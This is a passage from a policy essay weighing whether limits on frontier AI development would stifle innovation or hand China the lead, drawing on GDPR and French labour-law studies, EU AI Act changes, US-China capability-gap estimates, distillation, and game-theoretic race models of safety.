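The method can exaggerate Europe's loss if investors moved their money from Europe to America. Suppose each market starts with 100 deals a month and ten move to America. Europe has lost 10 per cent of its deals, but its remaining 90 are 18 per cent below America's 110. The researchers got similar results when they compared Europe with the rest of the world, so a boom only in America probably doesn't explain the gap. The fall was larger in the first six months than in the next six, so some of the loss may have been temporary, but the data stop in April 2019.

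Counting deals has an advantage over counting money, because a few large deals can greatly change the total invested. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) puts very large deals at about 73 per cent of the value of global AI investment. By one count, IT infrastructure received 65 per cent of European AI venture capital in 2025, but 28 per cent if the count covers only EU members. A rise or fall in European AI investment since the AI Act passed is therefore poor evidence of the Act's effects.

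Foreign investors pulled back the most after the GDPR took effect. *GDPR and the Localness of Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2019) reports that deals fell by 22.2 per cent where the lead investor came from outside the EU and by 12.1 per cent where the investor came from the start-up's own country. Distant investors presumably find it harder to judge whether a start-up complies.

Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, used a stricter comparison. They tested whether the gap in venture investment between Europe and the United States widened more in industries that handle a lot of data than in those that handle little. A general slump in European investment would hit both kinds of industry and cancel out. Even so, financing rounds with American investors and no EU ones fell by 19.2 per cent in the data-heavy industries.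 That drop is hard to dismiss as a coincidence, though it concerns only one kind of deal.

### The missing apps

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About 100,000 apps had been leaving the store each quarter, but about 600,000 left around the time the GDPR took effect. More than a third of the available apps disappeared. Few people would have noticed, because those apps accounted for about 3.3 per cent of usage.

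The number of new apps matters more, and it fell by 47.2 per cent. Usage of new apps fell by almost as much, 45.3 per cent, so the apps that never appeared would apparently have been about as popular as the ones that did. This suggests that developers could not predict well which apps would succeed. If they had predicted perfectly, they would have dropped only the apps that nobody wanted, and the share of usage going to new apps would hardly have changed. Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers eventually lose about a third of the value they get from the app market. Their estimate leaves out any benefit of better privacy that consumers do not themselves appreciate.

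The study has no control group. In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42.1 per cent of apps by EU developers left the store, but between 37.7 and 50 per cent of apps from six other countries, including India and Japan, also left. The researchers think the GDPR affected developers everywhere, since it covers anyone who handles the data of EU residents. Something else could have caused old apps to leave worldwide. The GDPR is still the more likely cause, because 29.7 per cent of apps that asked for sensitive data left within a quarter, compared with 15.6 per cent of those that did not.

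The cause of the fall in new apps is less certain. It began before the law took effect, perhaps because developers were anticipating the law or because the market was maturing. Entry also roughly halved in Apple's store, so a change in Google's policies can't be the whole explanation. In the researchers' survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one they had already developed. The survey confirms that the law deterred some apps, but not that it caused entry to halve. The paper had not been peer reviewed when it appeared.

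If the GDPR hurt Indian and Japanese developers as much as European ones, it reduced innovation without giving developers outside Europe much of an advantage. But the studies of venture investment suggest that European start-ups lost ground to American ones in raising money.

### French companies with 49 employees

Many French labour rules apply only to companies with 50 or more employees. These companies must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 per cent of payroll, establish a health and safety committee, and appoint a union representative. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen used this threshold in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* to study 182,347 companies between 1994 and 2007, measuring innovation by patents.

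Larger companies are generally more likely to hold patents, but the share of companies with a patent drops suddenly just below 50 employees. Owners seem to avoid inventions that would make the company grow past that threshold. To test this, the economists looked at how companies responded when foreign demand for their exports rose. Companies generally patented more, but those with 45 to 49 employees increased their patenting much less.

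To estimate the effect on the whole economy, Aghion and colleagues treat the rules as a tax on the profits of every company above the threshold. In their model, a tax at rate τ multiplies a large company's rate of innovation by

(1 − τ)^(1/(η − 1)),

where η describes how steeply the cost of research rises as a company does more of it. They set η at 1.5, which makes the exponent 2, and estimate τ at 2.6 per cent. A large company therefore innovates at 0.974² ≈ 0.95 of the rate it would reach without the rules. Other effects, such as companies staying small, bring the total loss of innovation to 5.7 per cent. Annual growth falls from 1.7 to 1.6 per cent, which would leave the economy about 1 per cent smaller after ten years.

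The economists found that the regulation reduced minor inventions but found no harm to radical ones, which they identified by how often later patents cited them or how novel their patent text was. A company takes on the whole burden at once when it crosses the threshold, so it has a reason to wait for an idea big enough to justify crossing.

This is the most convincing of the studies because it compares similar companies under the same government, but it is also the furthest from AI. Only 4,084 of the companies filed a patent, the sample leaves out the largest French firms, and the figure for the whole economy depends on the model. Patents would probably miss much of what AI laboratories invent, since a laboratory can keep a training method secret instead of patenting it.

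### Paperwork and waiting

There are cost estimates for the AI Act but no comparable causal study. In *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, Mills (2026) attributes to the European Commission an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. This figure is second-hand and best treated as a rough guide.

Suppose a start-up has a budget of €1 million a year and a frontier developer has one of €5 billion (both figures are invented). At the top of the range, compliance would cost the start-up 4 per cent of its budget if it sold one such system, and 12 per cent if it sold three. Even with 100 such systems, the frontier developer would spend €4 million on compliance, less than a tenth of 1 per cent of its budget. A law that makes frontier developers publish safety plans and report accidents might cost a little more.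 If compliance required 20 employees who each cost €400,000 a year, the bill would be €8 million, or 0.16 per cent of the developer's budget.

Waiting is much more expensive for the frontier developer, which spends about €1.2 billion in 90 days. If a 90-day waiting period wasted a tenth of that, the developer would lose about €120 million, roughly 3,000 times the highest estimate for one high-risk system. The start-up would not have to wait, though it would get the next frontier model later. The complaint that only large companies can afford rules therefore applies much more to paperwork than to waiting periods.

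To reduce the burden on smaller companies, the EU has extended simpler documentation and lower fines, once only for small and medium-sized enterprises, to companies with fewer than 750 employees that also stay below certain financial limits, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). This helps, but the new threshold gives a company with 740 employees a reason to hesitate before it grows, much like French companies with 49. The incentive is probably weaker than in France because the company already has some duties under the Act.

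### Products that reach Europe late

The best-known AI products withheld from Europeans are the features that Meta and Apple held back in 2024. Neither case is strong evidence about the AI Act's effects. *Innovation Can’t Win* links Meta's decision to privacy law. The Act's first provisions did not apply until February 2025, so Apple may have been reacting partly to rules it expected.

In both cases the companies had already built the features. European users had to wait for them, which was a real loss, and the delay matters if a country's influence depends on how widely it uses AI. But the features were no less advanced, and the delay does not show that European rules slowed the development of AI models in California.

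### Why the EU postponed its high-risk duties

The EU has admitted that part of the AI Act was more burdensome than it had planned. It has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices and toys, according to an announcement of the final vote on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

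The text that the Council of the EU approved gives a practical reason for the postponement. The bodies that write technical standards and the national authorities that should supervise companies were late, which made the burden "heavier than expected". The standards matter because the Act mostly describes outcomes. A lawyer quoted in TechTarget's *EU AI Act compliance deadline is here* (2026) says they are meant to give companies a clear list of ways to comply. Without them, a company could spend money on compliance and still not know whether it had done enough. The postponement came into force only six days before the original deadline, so careful companies had to prepare for that deadline anyway.

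Marilena Raouna, the Cypriot deputy minister for European affairs, called the change a decisive step "towards a more competitive European Union". EU leaders had asked for simpler rules in late 2024, after reports by Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi on Europe's economy.

The official reason supports a narrower claim than the objection makes, namely that unclear rules do more harm than clear ones. Some of the GDPR evidence is consistent with this. Jia and his co-authors name uncertainty about compliance as one possible reason investors hesitated, and 36 per cent of the German app developers said they did not know the law's details. But uncertainty can't be the whole explanation. It was presumably greatest between the GDPR's adoption in 2016 and its start in 2018, yet venture investment fell much less in those years than afterwards.

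Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are themselves too demanding. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that the EU has only delayed the problem. If she is right, companies will still find the duties too heavy in December 2027, even with standards to follow, whereas if the official explanation is right, most of the difficulty should have gone by then. Companies should not count on another delay, since the new dates are fixed whether or not the standards are ready, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

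One detail of the law could discourage innovation. Legal 500 notes that the Act will cover a high-risk system already on the market only if the company significantly changes its design after the new date. A company with an adequate hiring tool could avoid the duties by not redesigning it significantly. This spares companies a sudden cost for existing products, but it also rewards them for not making major improvements.

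The postponement is weak evidence about frontier models, because the EU did not postpone its rules for them. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the duties on general-purpose models continued as planned and that the EU's AI Office gained stronger powers. The office can now impose periodic penalties of up to 5 per cent of a company's average daily turnover while a violation continues, or about €1.4 million a day for a company with a turnover of €10 billion a year. The EU eased the rules for companies that make hiring or medical software while strengthening its supervision of the largest developers, which suggests that it did not see frontier rules as the main obstacle to innovation.

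### Rules that prompt innovation

In 1995 Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that some regulations, such as environmental ones, can increase innovation. A company that has to cut its pollution may discover a cheaper way to make its product. The modest version of this *Porter hypothesis* is that rules prompt inventions in the area they regulate, such as cleaner engines. The ambitious version is that companies gain more from those inventions than they spend on complying.

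The review of environmental rules that Abiri cites gives the ambitious version little support. It found small effects on competitiveness, which is evidence against large gains as well as large losses.

Studies of labour law disagree about whether regulation reduces innovation. Aghion and colleagues cite work by Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian in which stronger protection against dismissal increased innovation. Employees who cannot easily be threatened with dismissal can put effort into a new idea without fearing that the company will use that threat to take the gains. But in Spain, innovation rose after the country relaxed a rule that applied only to larger companies. Griffith and Macartney compared subsidiaries of the same multinationals in different countries and found that job protection harmed radical innovation but not minor inventions, the reverse of the French result. Because the findings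 on one kind of rule differ so much, it would be rash to predict the effect of another kind by assuming that regulation generally helps or hurts innovation.

In two cases, regulation seems to have changed what people invented as well as how much. About half of new apps asked for at least one privacy-sensitive permission before the GDPR, and about 44 per cent did afterwards, although part of that decline continued an earlier trend. French companies above the employment threshold shifted towards patents for labour-saving automation, which makes sense when a rule makes it costly to employ more people.

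For AI, this means the design of a limit could matter a lot. A cap on training compute might prompt developers to find more efficient training methods, which would weaken the cap. A capability threshold might instead prompt them to develop better safeguards, as its supporters want. It would also reward developers for making a model look safer than it is, so the benefit depends on good tests.

Rules could also help by increasing trust. INFORMS cites Pew surveys in which 91 per cent of respondents believed they had lost control over how companies collect and use their personal information. Some of these people might use a product more if they trusted the law to protect them, and a hospital might buy an AI system sooner if it had been independently checked. The evidence from the GDPR is mixed. Janßen and colleagues mention studies in which the customers who stayed with a company became valuable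 enough to make up for those who left. But they themselves found lower total usage of new apps, so greater trust did not make up for the missing products in that case.

### What China's progress shows

Chinese laboratories have closed much of the gap with American ones while their government has required them to register AI services before offering them to the public. *Innovation Can't Win* adds that Chinese companies must label AI-generated output and disclose their training data and algorithms to the government. This is good evidence against the strongest version of the objection, that any compulsory check before release prevents fast progress.

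China's experience does not show that the checks did not slow AI development, because nobody can observe how fast the country would have advanced without them. China's AI companies also had help. *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025) reports wide agreement among experts that apparently "unlimited" venture capital and government funding were among the country's main advantages in AI, though its data come from before 2019. Chinese developers also face less foreign competition at home, since OpenAI and Anthropic restrict their services there. Because a laboratory can train and test a model for as long as it likes before the registration requirement applies, China's experience supports checks at release much more than it supports requiring a licence to train.

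### When slowing down is the purpose

EU lawmakers wrote the GDPR to protect privacy, and any loss of apps or investment was a side effect. Supporters of limits on frontier training, by contrast, want capabilities to grow more slowly. Lifland estimates that Amodei's waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Amodei would consider that delay the benefit of the rule, though Trump would consider it a drawback. A study that found no delay would suggest that the rule had failed.

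A fair test of such a limit would therefore look for losses that its supporters do not want, such as less useful software from small companies and, possibly, slower safety research. If weak models teach researchers little, as Amodei argues, researchers may need the next generation of models to study its dangers. A pause in training would also delay that work, but a waiting period between training and use would not, because researchers could study the finished model in the meantime.

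The app study also describes a market very different from frontier AI. About 200,000 new apps used to appear in each store every quarter, and nobody knew which ones would succeed, so fewer attempts meant fewer successes. Only a few companies train frontier models, and limiting them would leave thousands of others free to build products on existing models. The number of new AI products might hardly change at first, but it would fall later if those products depended on better models.

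The French study may offer a more useful warning, because companies that faced a fixed burden gave up small improvements and kept the large ones. Amodei's waiting period would impose a similar burden, since the wait would be the same for small and large improvements. With a 90-day wait after each step, a laboratory that reached a given level of capability in four steps would wait 360 days in total, while one that took two steps would wait 180. Developers might therefore take fewer, larger steps, which would make each new model harder to predict and test. Congress could reduce that incentive by making the wait longer for larger jumps in capability.

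## Whether slower American development would hand the lead to China

Supporters of limits on frontier training want American laboratories to slow down. This would give China the lead only if Chinese laboratories kept up something like their present speed, and they may not, because they learn a great deal from American models. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore care less about how far behind China is today than about how far behind it would be if America slowed down. Some of what Chinese models can do comes from China's own chips, researchers and data, and the rest comes from America through smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training material and espionage.

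### How far behind Chinese models are

The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

A gap in scores can also be converted into months. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. In late 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3, a gap of 8.7 points, or about seven and a half months at that pace. But Epoch's uncertainty range for Qwen3-Max alone runs from 139.8 to 153.2, almost a year of progress, so the average over many models is more reliable than any one comparison.

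Epoch measures the lead by public release dates. ChinaTalk argues that this understates the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their best models for months while Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out. Adding two months for this, the writer's personal estimate, brings the lead to about nine months.

Most other measurements from 2026 put the gap at three to nine months. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that DeepSeek said its V4 model trailed the frontier by about three to six months. Britain's AI Security Institute put the best Chinese open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV. A joint American and British government assessment found that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July, was about six months behind in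 cyber capabilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

Estimates of the lag also depend on how it is measured. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have been four months behind closed ones since January 2026, with an average gap of eight points. If scores rise 14 points a year, an eight-point gap would equal almost seven months. Because progress comes in jumps, counting the days between releases can give quite a different answer from converting a gap in scores into time.

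The latest reports suggest that the gap is widening again. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published by Tom's Hardware in late November, cites an Epoch estimate that the Chinese model GLM 5.3 is six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and says the lag could grow to nine months. On an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. Artificial Analysis recently changed its method, which slightly lowered Chinese models' scores, so these results can't be compared directly with the summer's.

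Headlines about China catching up often follow a big Chinese release, when the gap is at its smallest. Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose to publish, and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July and, according to *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (Associated Press, 2026), ninth by mid-September.

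### What the compute gap is worth

A lead of seven to nine months is surprisingly short given how many more chips America has. The Institute for Progress (IFP), the Washington think tank from which ChinaTalk takes its figures, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute, IFP expects that advantage alone to produce a lead of about 13 months.

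Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months. If America has r times as much compute as China, the expected lead in months is

3.25 × log₂(r),

where log₂(r) is the number of doublings in r. The result doesn't depend very strongly on r. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories have one to two orders of magnitude more compute, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. A ratio of 10 would give a lead of about 11 months and a ratio of 100 about 22 months, so a tenfold disagreement over chips makes a difference of 11 months.

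The observed lead is only about half of 13 months, so something is helping Chinese laboratories make up the rest. ChinaTalk doubts that better use of chips explains the difference, although DeepSeek is known for doing a lot with few chips. American laboratories can run more experiments, so they should find at least as many efficient methods, and they also adopt those that Chinese researchers publish.

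### What copying gives back

IFP's explanation is distillation, which it thinks recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months. That equals two doublings, so copying American models helps Chinese companies about as much as having four times as many chips. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* makes the same comparison.

The estimate rests on little evidence. IFP calibrated it partly on DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model. In what appears to be one of them, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples written by its most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. This shows that a weak model can learn quickly from a strong one. But DeepSeek owned both models and could see everything the stronger one wrote. A Chinese laboratory copying Claude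 sees less of what Claude writes and starts from a much better model of its own, so it may gain less.

Saif Khan, a policy researcher in Washington, estimates that without distillation the gap could almost double. That matches IFP's figure, but Khan has written for IFP, so the two estimates may not be independent.

Others think distillation matters much less. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that distillation gives a model a useful start in reasoning, but argues that it is far from the main source of Chinese progress and that cutting it off would not slow Chinese laboratories much. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* finds the effect of the campaigns Anthropic has exposed "very mixed". Many developers use a strong model for routine work such as cleaning their own data, and outsiders find it hard to tell how much that helps.

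The dependence probably also varies between companies. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* argues that China's technology giants need distillation less than independent laboratories do, because they have data from their other businesses, and noted that Anthropic had not caught any of the giants distilling its models. Anthropic has since accused Alibaba of exchanging more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months, so at least one giant apparently found copying worthwhile.

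ChinaTalk thinks the full benefit of following America is somewhat larger than 6.5 months, because distillation is only one part of it. Chinese laboratories can also adopt methods that American ones have already shown to work, buy the same practice tasks for training models a few months later at a fraction of the price, or steal secrets. Imitation can be fast even when little is public. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* mentions that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

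ChinaTalk adds the months China gains by copying to the observed lag and concludes that China would be about 13 to 14 months behind without American help. These figures aren't perfectly consistent. If American compute provides a 13-month lead and copying recovers more than 6.5 months of it, the remaining lead should be less than 6.5 months, but ChinaTalk puts the true lead at about nine. Either the chips provide more than 13 months or copying recovers less than ChinaTalk estimates. Any of these numbers could easily be off by two or three months.

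### Limiting what American laboratories can use

ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. One restricts what laboratories may use, such as compute or AI assistance with AI research. If America halved its laboratories' compute and China changed nothing, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would fall from 16 to 8, and the lead from compute alone would fall by 3.25 months, from 13 to 9.75. China now recovers about half of the gap, or 6.5 months, by copying. The remaining lead would depend on whether copying still recovered 6.5 months or only about half of the smaller gap.

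| Compute that American laboratories keep | Ratio to Chinese compute | Lead from compute alone | Lead if copying still recovers 6.5 months | Lead if copying recovers half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 to 1 | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 to 1 | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 4 to 1 | 6.5 months | None | 3.25 months |

The last column seems more realistic, because a follower has less left to copy as it gets closer to the leader. ChinaTalk expects limits of this kind to erase a good part of the American lead, but not all of it. The table supports that for a cut of a half, but after a cut of three quarters, America might no longer be ahead.

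America loses the 3.25 months only once if compute then grows equally fast in both countries. Freezing American compute would be much riskier, because each later doubling of Chinese compute would shorten the lead by another 3.25 months. If Chinese compute doubled every year (an invented rate) and copying still recovered 6.5 months, the lead would be gone in two years. A compute cap that America adopts alone would therefore have to rise over time or expire.

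Most safety rules take away far less compute than this. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of AI safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1 to 2 per cent. If that means losing 2 per cent of compute, America's lead would shrink by about three days.

A complete halt lasting a year, by contrast, would probably let China draw level, since America's lead is perhaps seven to nine months. Chinese laboratories could keep learning from the American models already on the market until they had matched them. After that, they would have no models to follow and would have to push forward with far fewer chips.

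### Holding finished models back

In ChinaTalk's other scenario, American laboratories keep building at full speed but wait longer before releasing their models to the public. Chinese laboratories would wait longer for new models to learn from.

Suppose American companies now hold their models back for two months before release and China trails the released models by seven, so the true lead is nine months. Suppose the companies then delay release by a further six months. If Chinese progress depended entirely on released American models, the true lead would grow to 15 months. If it did not depend on them at all, the lead would stay at nine. If half of the delay passed on to China, the lead would be 12 months.

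The public would see a smaller lead than the real one, because American models would now be eight months old when they came out. China would appear to trail by seven months if it depended entirely on American releases, four if it depended on them partly, and one if it didn't depend on them at all. In the last two cases, a measure like Epoch's would show China catching up even while the true American lead held steady or grew. Congress might then repeal the policy even though it was working.

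ChinaTalk expects longer delays to preserve the true lead and perhaps widen it. Delays cannot widen the lead indefinitely, because they can remove only the advantage China gains by following, which is around 6.5 months or a little more. mtslive's *America First* also suggests that American laboratories could slow the spread of new capabilities and keep their lead if they coordinated, though it calls the idea speculation.

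Delaying the release of models improves safety less than limiting compute does, because capabilities keep growing inside the laboratory. Longer delays also cost the companies revenue. ChinaTalk thinks this money would not necessarily go to Chinese competitors, but American companies would have less to spend on chips.

ChinaTalk suggests combining the two approaches. In the example above, halving compute would set America back about three months, and a six-month delay in releases would recover about three if half of that delay carried over to China. But under Amodei's proposed waiting period, companies could still sell their new models, so Chinese laboratories could still copy them.

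### What could upset the calculation

The estimate of 3.25 months per doubling comes from a period when people did most AI research. If AI does more of that work, a laboratory with more chips can run more automated researchers. Anthropic expects a lead in compute to become a lead in methods as well, and the Council on Foreign Relations suggests the gap may already be widening for this reason.

That would help America if it kept going, but it would also make some limits more damaging to its lead. Suppose America bans AI from AI research while China uses it to double its own speed. China would gain a month on America every month and could close a nine-month gap in nine months. China would first have to build models good enough to do the research, and it would have fewer chips to run them on. Still, a unilateral limit on automated research looks much riskier than it does in the compute table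 if the limit lasts until Chinese models reach that level.

China could also make more chips of its own, though it doesn't seem close to catching up. America makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's leading chip designer, produces 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Memory is another bottleneck, as only about 16 per cent of Huawei's AI chips this year use Chinese-made memory.

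The Chinese government could make better use of scarce chips by pooling them in one project. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* assumes that China does this, while America barely pools its chips and continues to enforce its chip controls poorly. It still forecasts that America will have more compute than China in 2027. Judging the effect of a slowdown that lasted into the 2030s would require a longer forecast.

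Export controls could widen the American lead sooner. By the end of 2027, 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI compute. If China lost all of them, and the ratio of American to Chinese compute were otherwise still 16 to 1, the ratio would rise to 48 to 1 and the lead from compute alone would grow to about 18 months. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally and smuggle others, but they rent most of them in foreign data centres. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives because sending their training data to rented servers there could have taken months.

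The US government has recently tightened its rules on such rentals. Tom's Hardware cites reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu has postponed releases because it lacks advanced chips, while data centres elsewhere in Asia have spare capacity. If those reports are right, the restrictions are already slowing at least one leading Chinese laboratory.

Loosening the controls would have the opposite effect. Letting China double its compute would shorten America's lead by 3.25 months, exactly as much as if America halved its own. David Sacks has said America is only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts", but as White House adviser he also pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales. By this estimate, someone who opposes a strict compute limit because it would shorten the lead should be just as worried about selling China large numbers of chips.

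### Why some people expect China to overtake

After DeepSeek released V4 in April, Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) argued that China may gradually be winning. Stanford University's AI Index seems to support this view. According to Qi, it puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, and Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) says the index shows that China has largely erased the American advantage. But this percentage, like the figures Abiri cites, is a poor measure of how many months apart the models are, especially on tests where all the best models already score highly.

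Other predictions rely on China's engineers, electricity and data. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a researcher at GovAI, finds that none of these would let China overtake during an American slowdown.

China trains many engineers, but of 100 Chinese-born or Chinese-trained AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China also generates about twice as much electricity as America. Cheap power helps it run less efficient chips, but it can't replace the advanced chips and memory that China lacks. Chinese-language text makes up only about 1.1 per cent of web content, and raw text now matters less for training. Qian cites an estimate that the first stage of training, which uses most of that text, will take 7 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute by late 2026, down from 67 per cent in early 2024.

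Her argument is convincing for a slowdown of a year or two, but over a decade, researchers could move back to China and Chinese factories could improve.

Some Chinese executives also doubt that they can overtake America by following it. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has forbidden the company's AI laboratory to distil other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, one reason is that he thinks copying Claude can keep closing the gap but makes it hard to surpass the original. If other Chinese laboratories did the same, they might fall further behind at first. But they would also depend less on America, so a later American slowdown would slow them less.

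Qian doubts that better numbers would settle the political argument. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would make a slowdown acceptable, nobody had a clear answer. A politician who never names a figure can reject a slowdown whether the lead is six months or 24.

### From better models to national power

Taking the lead in models would not automatically make China richer or stronger than America. Anthropic considers model capability the most important part of the competition, but concedes that China could make up for slightly weaker models by putting them to use faster in its economy and security services, and by persuading other countries to adopt them. China is trying to do this. Kyle Chan told Congress in April that China's "AI Plus" programme aims to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, scientific research and government.

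Using AI widely also takes a lot of chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect a country's whole AI industry more than any single training run. China may therefore train an excellent model and still struggle to run it for every factory and hospital that wants it. Halving the compute that American laboratories use for training need not cause the same problem in America, because companies could use the spare chips to serve customers.

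The commercial evidence is mixed. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Better models therefore seem to bring in money, although American companies also charge more. But Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that in April 2026 four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, were Chinese. It also reports that the most popular model on the coding tool Cursor changed almost every month in 2025. If customers switch that easily, a company that falls behind for a few months loses sales but can win them back.

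Slower frontier AI development need not mean slower economic growth either. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether America should slow down at all. If it has to, they would move resources from the riskiest AI research to safety work and to spreading the benefits of existing models.

The military consequences are harder to judge. Anthropic says a government could, within weeks, deploy a new capability for finding software flaws or coordinating drones. If so, a lead of a few months could matter in a crisis, as the Mythos case suggests for cyberattacks. It probably matters less for drones, given Bauschard's point about factories. China's army also already uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, even though those models are months behind the best American ones.

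## Whether a narrower lead makes AI development less safe

A lead of a few months can give a country some power, but the objection to strict controls also requires that losing the lead makes AI more dangerous. Nobody can test this claim by experiment, so economists and political scientists study it with mathematical models in which each side decides how much speed to give up for safety. The models are too simple to predict what America and China will do, but they show which facts the claim depends on.

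### How much safety a leader can afford

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

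A team values its own safe AI at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe AI at 1 − e, where e stands for *enmity*. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a level just below s − D. Winning is then worth about s − D to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower stays behind as long as

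s − D ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of D/e, or complete safety if D/e is above 1, which is the formula Armstrong and colleagues give.

With a lead of D = 0.3 and e = 0.5, the leader holds a safety level of 0.6 and the risk of disaster is 40 per cent. If its lead shrank to 0.2, it would have to cut its safety level to 0.4, and the risk would rise to 60 per cent. So in this model a narrower lead makes the race more dangerous. This happens because the leader reduces its precautions, even if the follower is neither reckless nor malicious. Both teams have the same values, so a Chinese lead would be as safe as an American lead of the same size, and the model doesn't support the separate worry that China would take less care.

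More teams also make the race more dangerous, because somebody is more likely to be close behind the leader. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1 and enmity is at its maximum, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give an average risk of 67 per cent for two teams and 83 per cent for five. Halving enmity reduces the risk for two teams to 42 per cent. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a related 2026 result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, that splitting an industry's resources among more companies shifts them towards speed.

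An American laboratory's nearest rival is usually another American laboratory, since by Amodei's account they are rarely more than a few months apart. A law that slows all of them equally leaves the gaps between them unchanged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory has an American rival 0.1 behind with enmity 0.2, and a Chinese rival 0.3 behind with enmity 0.5. Competition with the American rival limits its safety level to 0.5 and competition with the Chinese one limits it to 0.6, so it chooses 0.5. If a law cut its lead over the Chinese rival to 0.25, the Chinese limit would also fall to 0.5 and the laboratory would still choose 0.5, though any further delay would lower its safety level. In this example, America could lose some of its lead over China without its laboratories becoming less careful.

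### A law for the leader, access and a law for both

In the earlier example of two teams with D = 0.3 and e = 0.5, suppose a law forces only the leader up to a safety level of 0.8. The follower can then win with a safety level just under 0.5, which is worth more to it than the 0.4 it would get by letting the leader win. It therefore overtakes the leader, and the risk of disaster rises from 40 to about 50 per cent. This illustrates the common objection that a law making the leader safer can increase the overall danger.

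The effect on risk depends on how strict the law is. Requiring a safety level between 0.6 and 0.9 raises the risk, but requiring one above 0.9 lowers it. If the law requires complete safety, the leader becomes so slow that the follower can win with a safety level just under 0.7. The risk then falls to about 30 per cent, though this would not much reassure a government that cares who wins.

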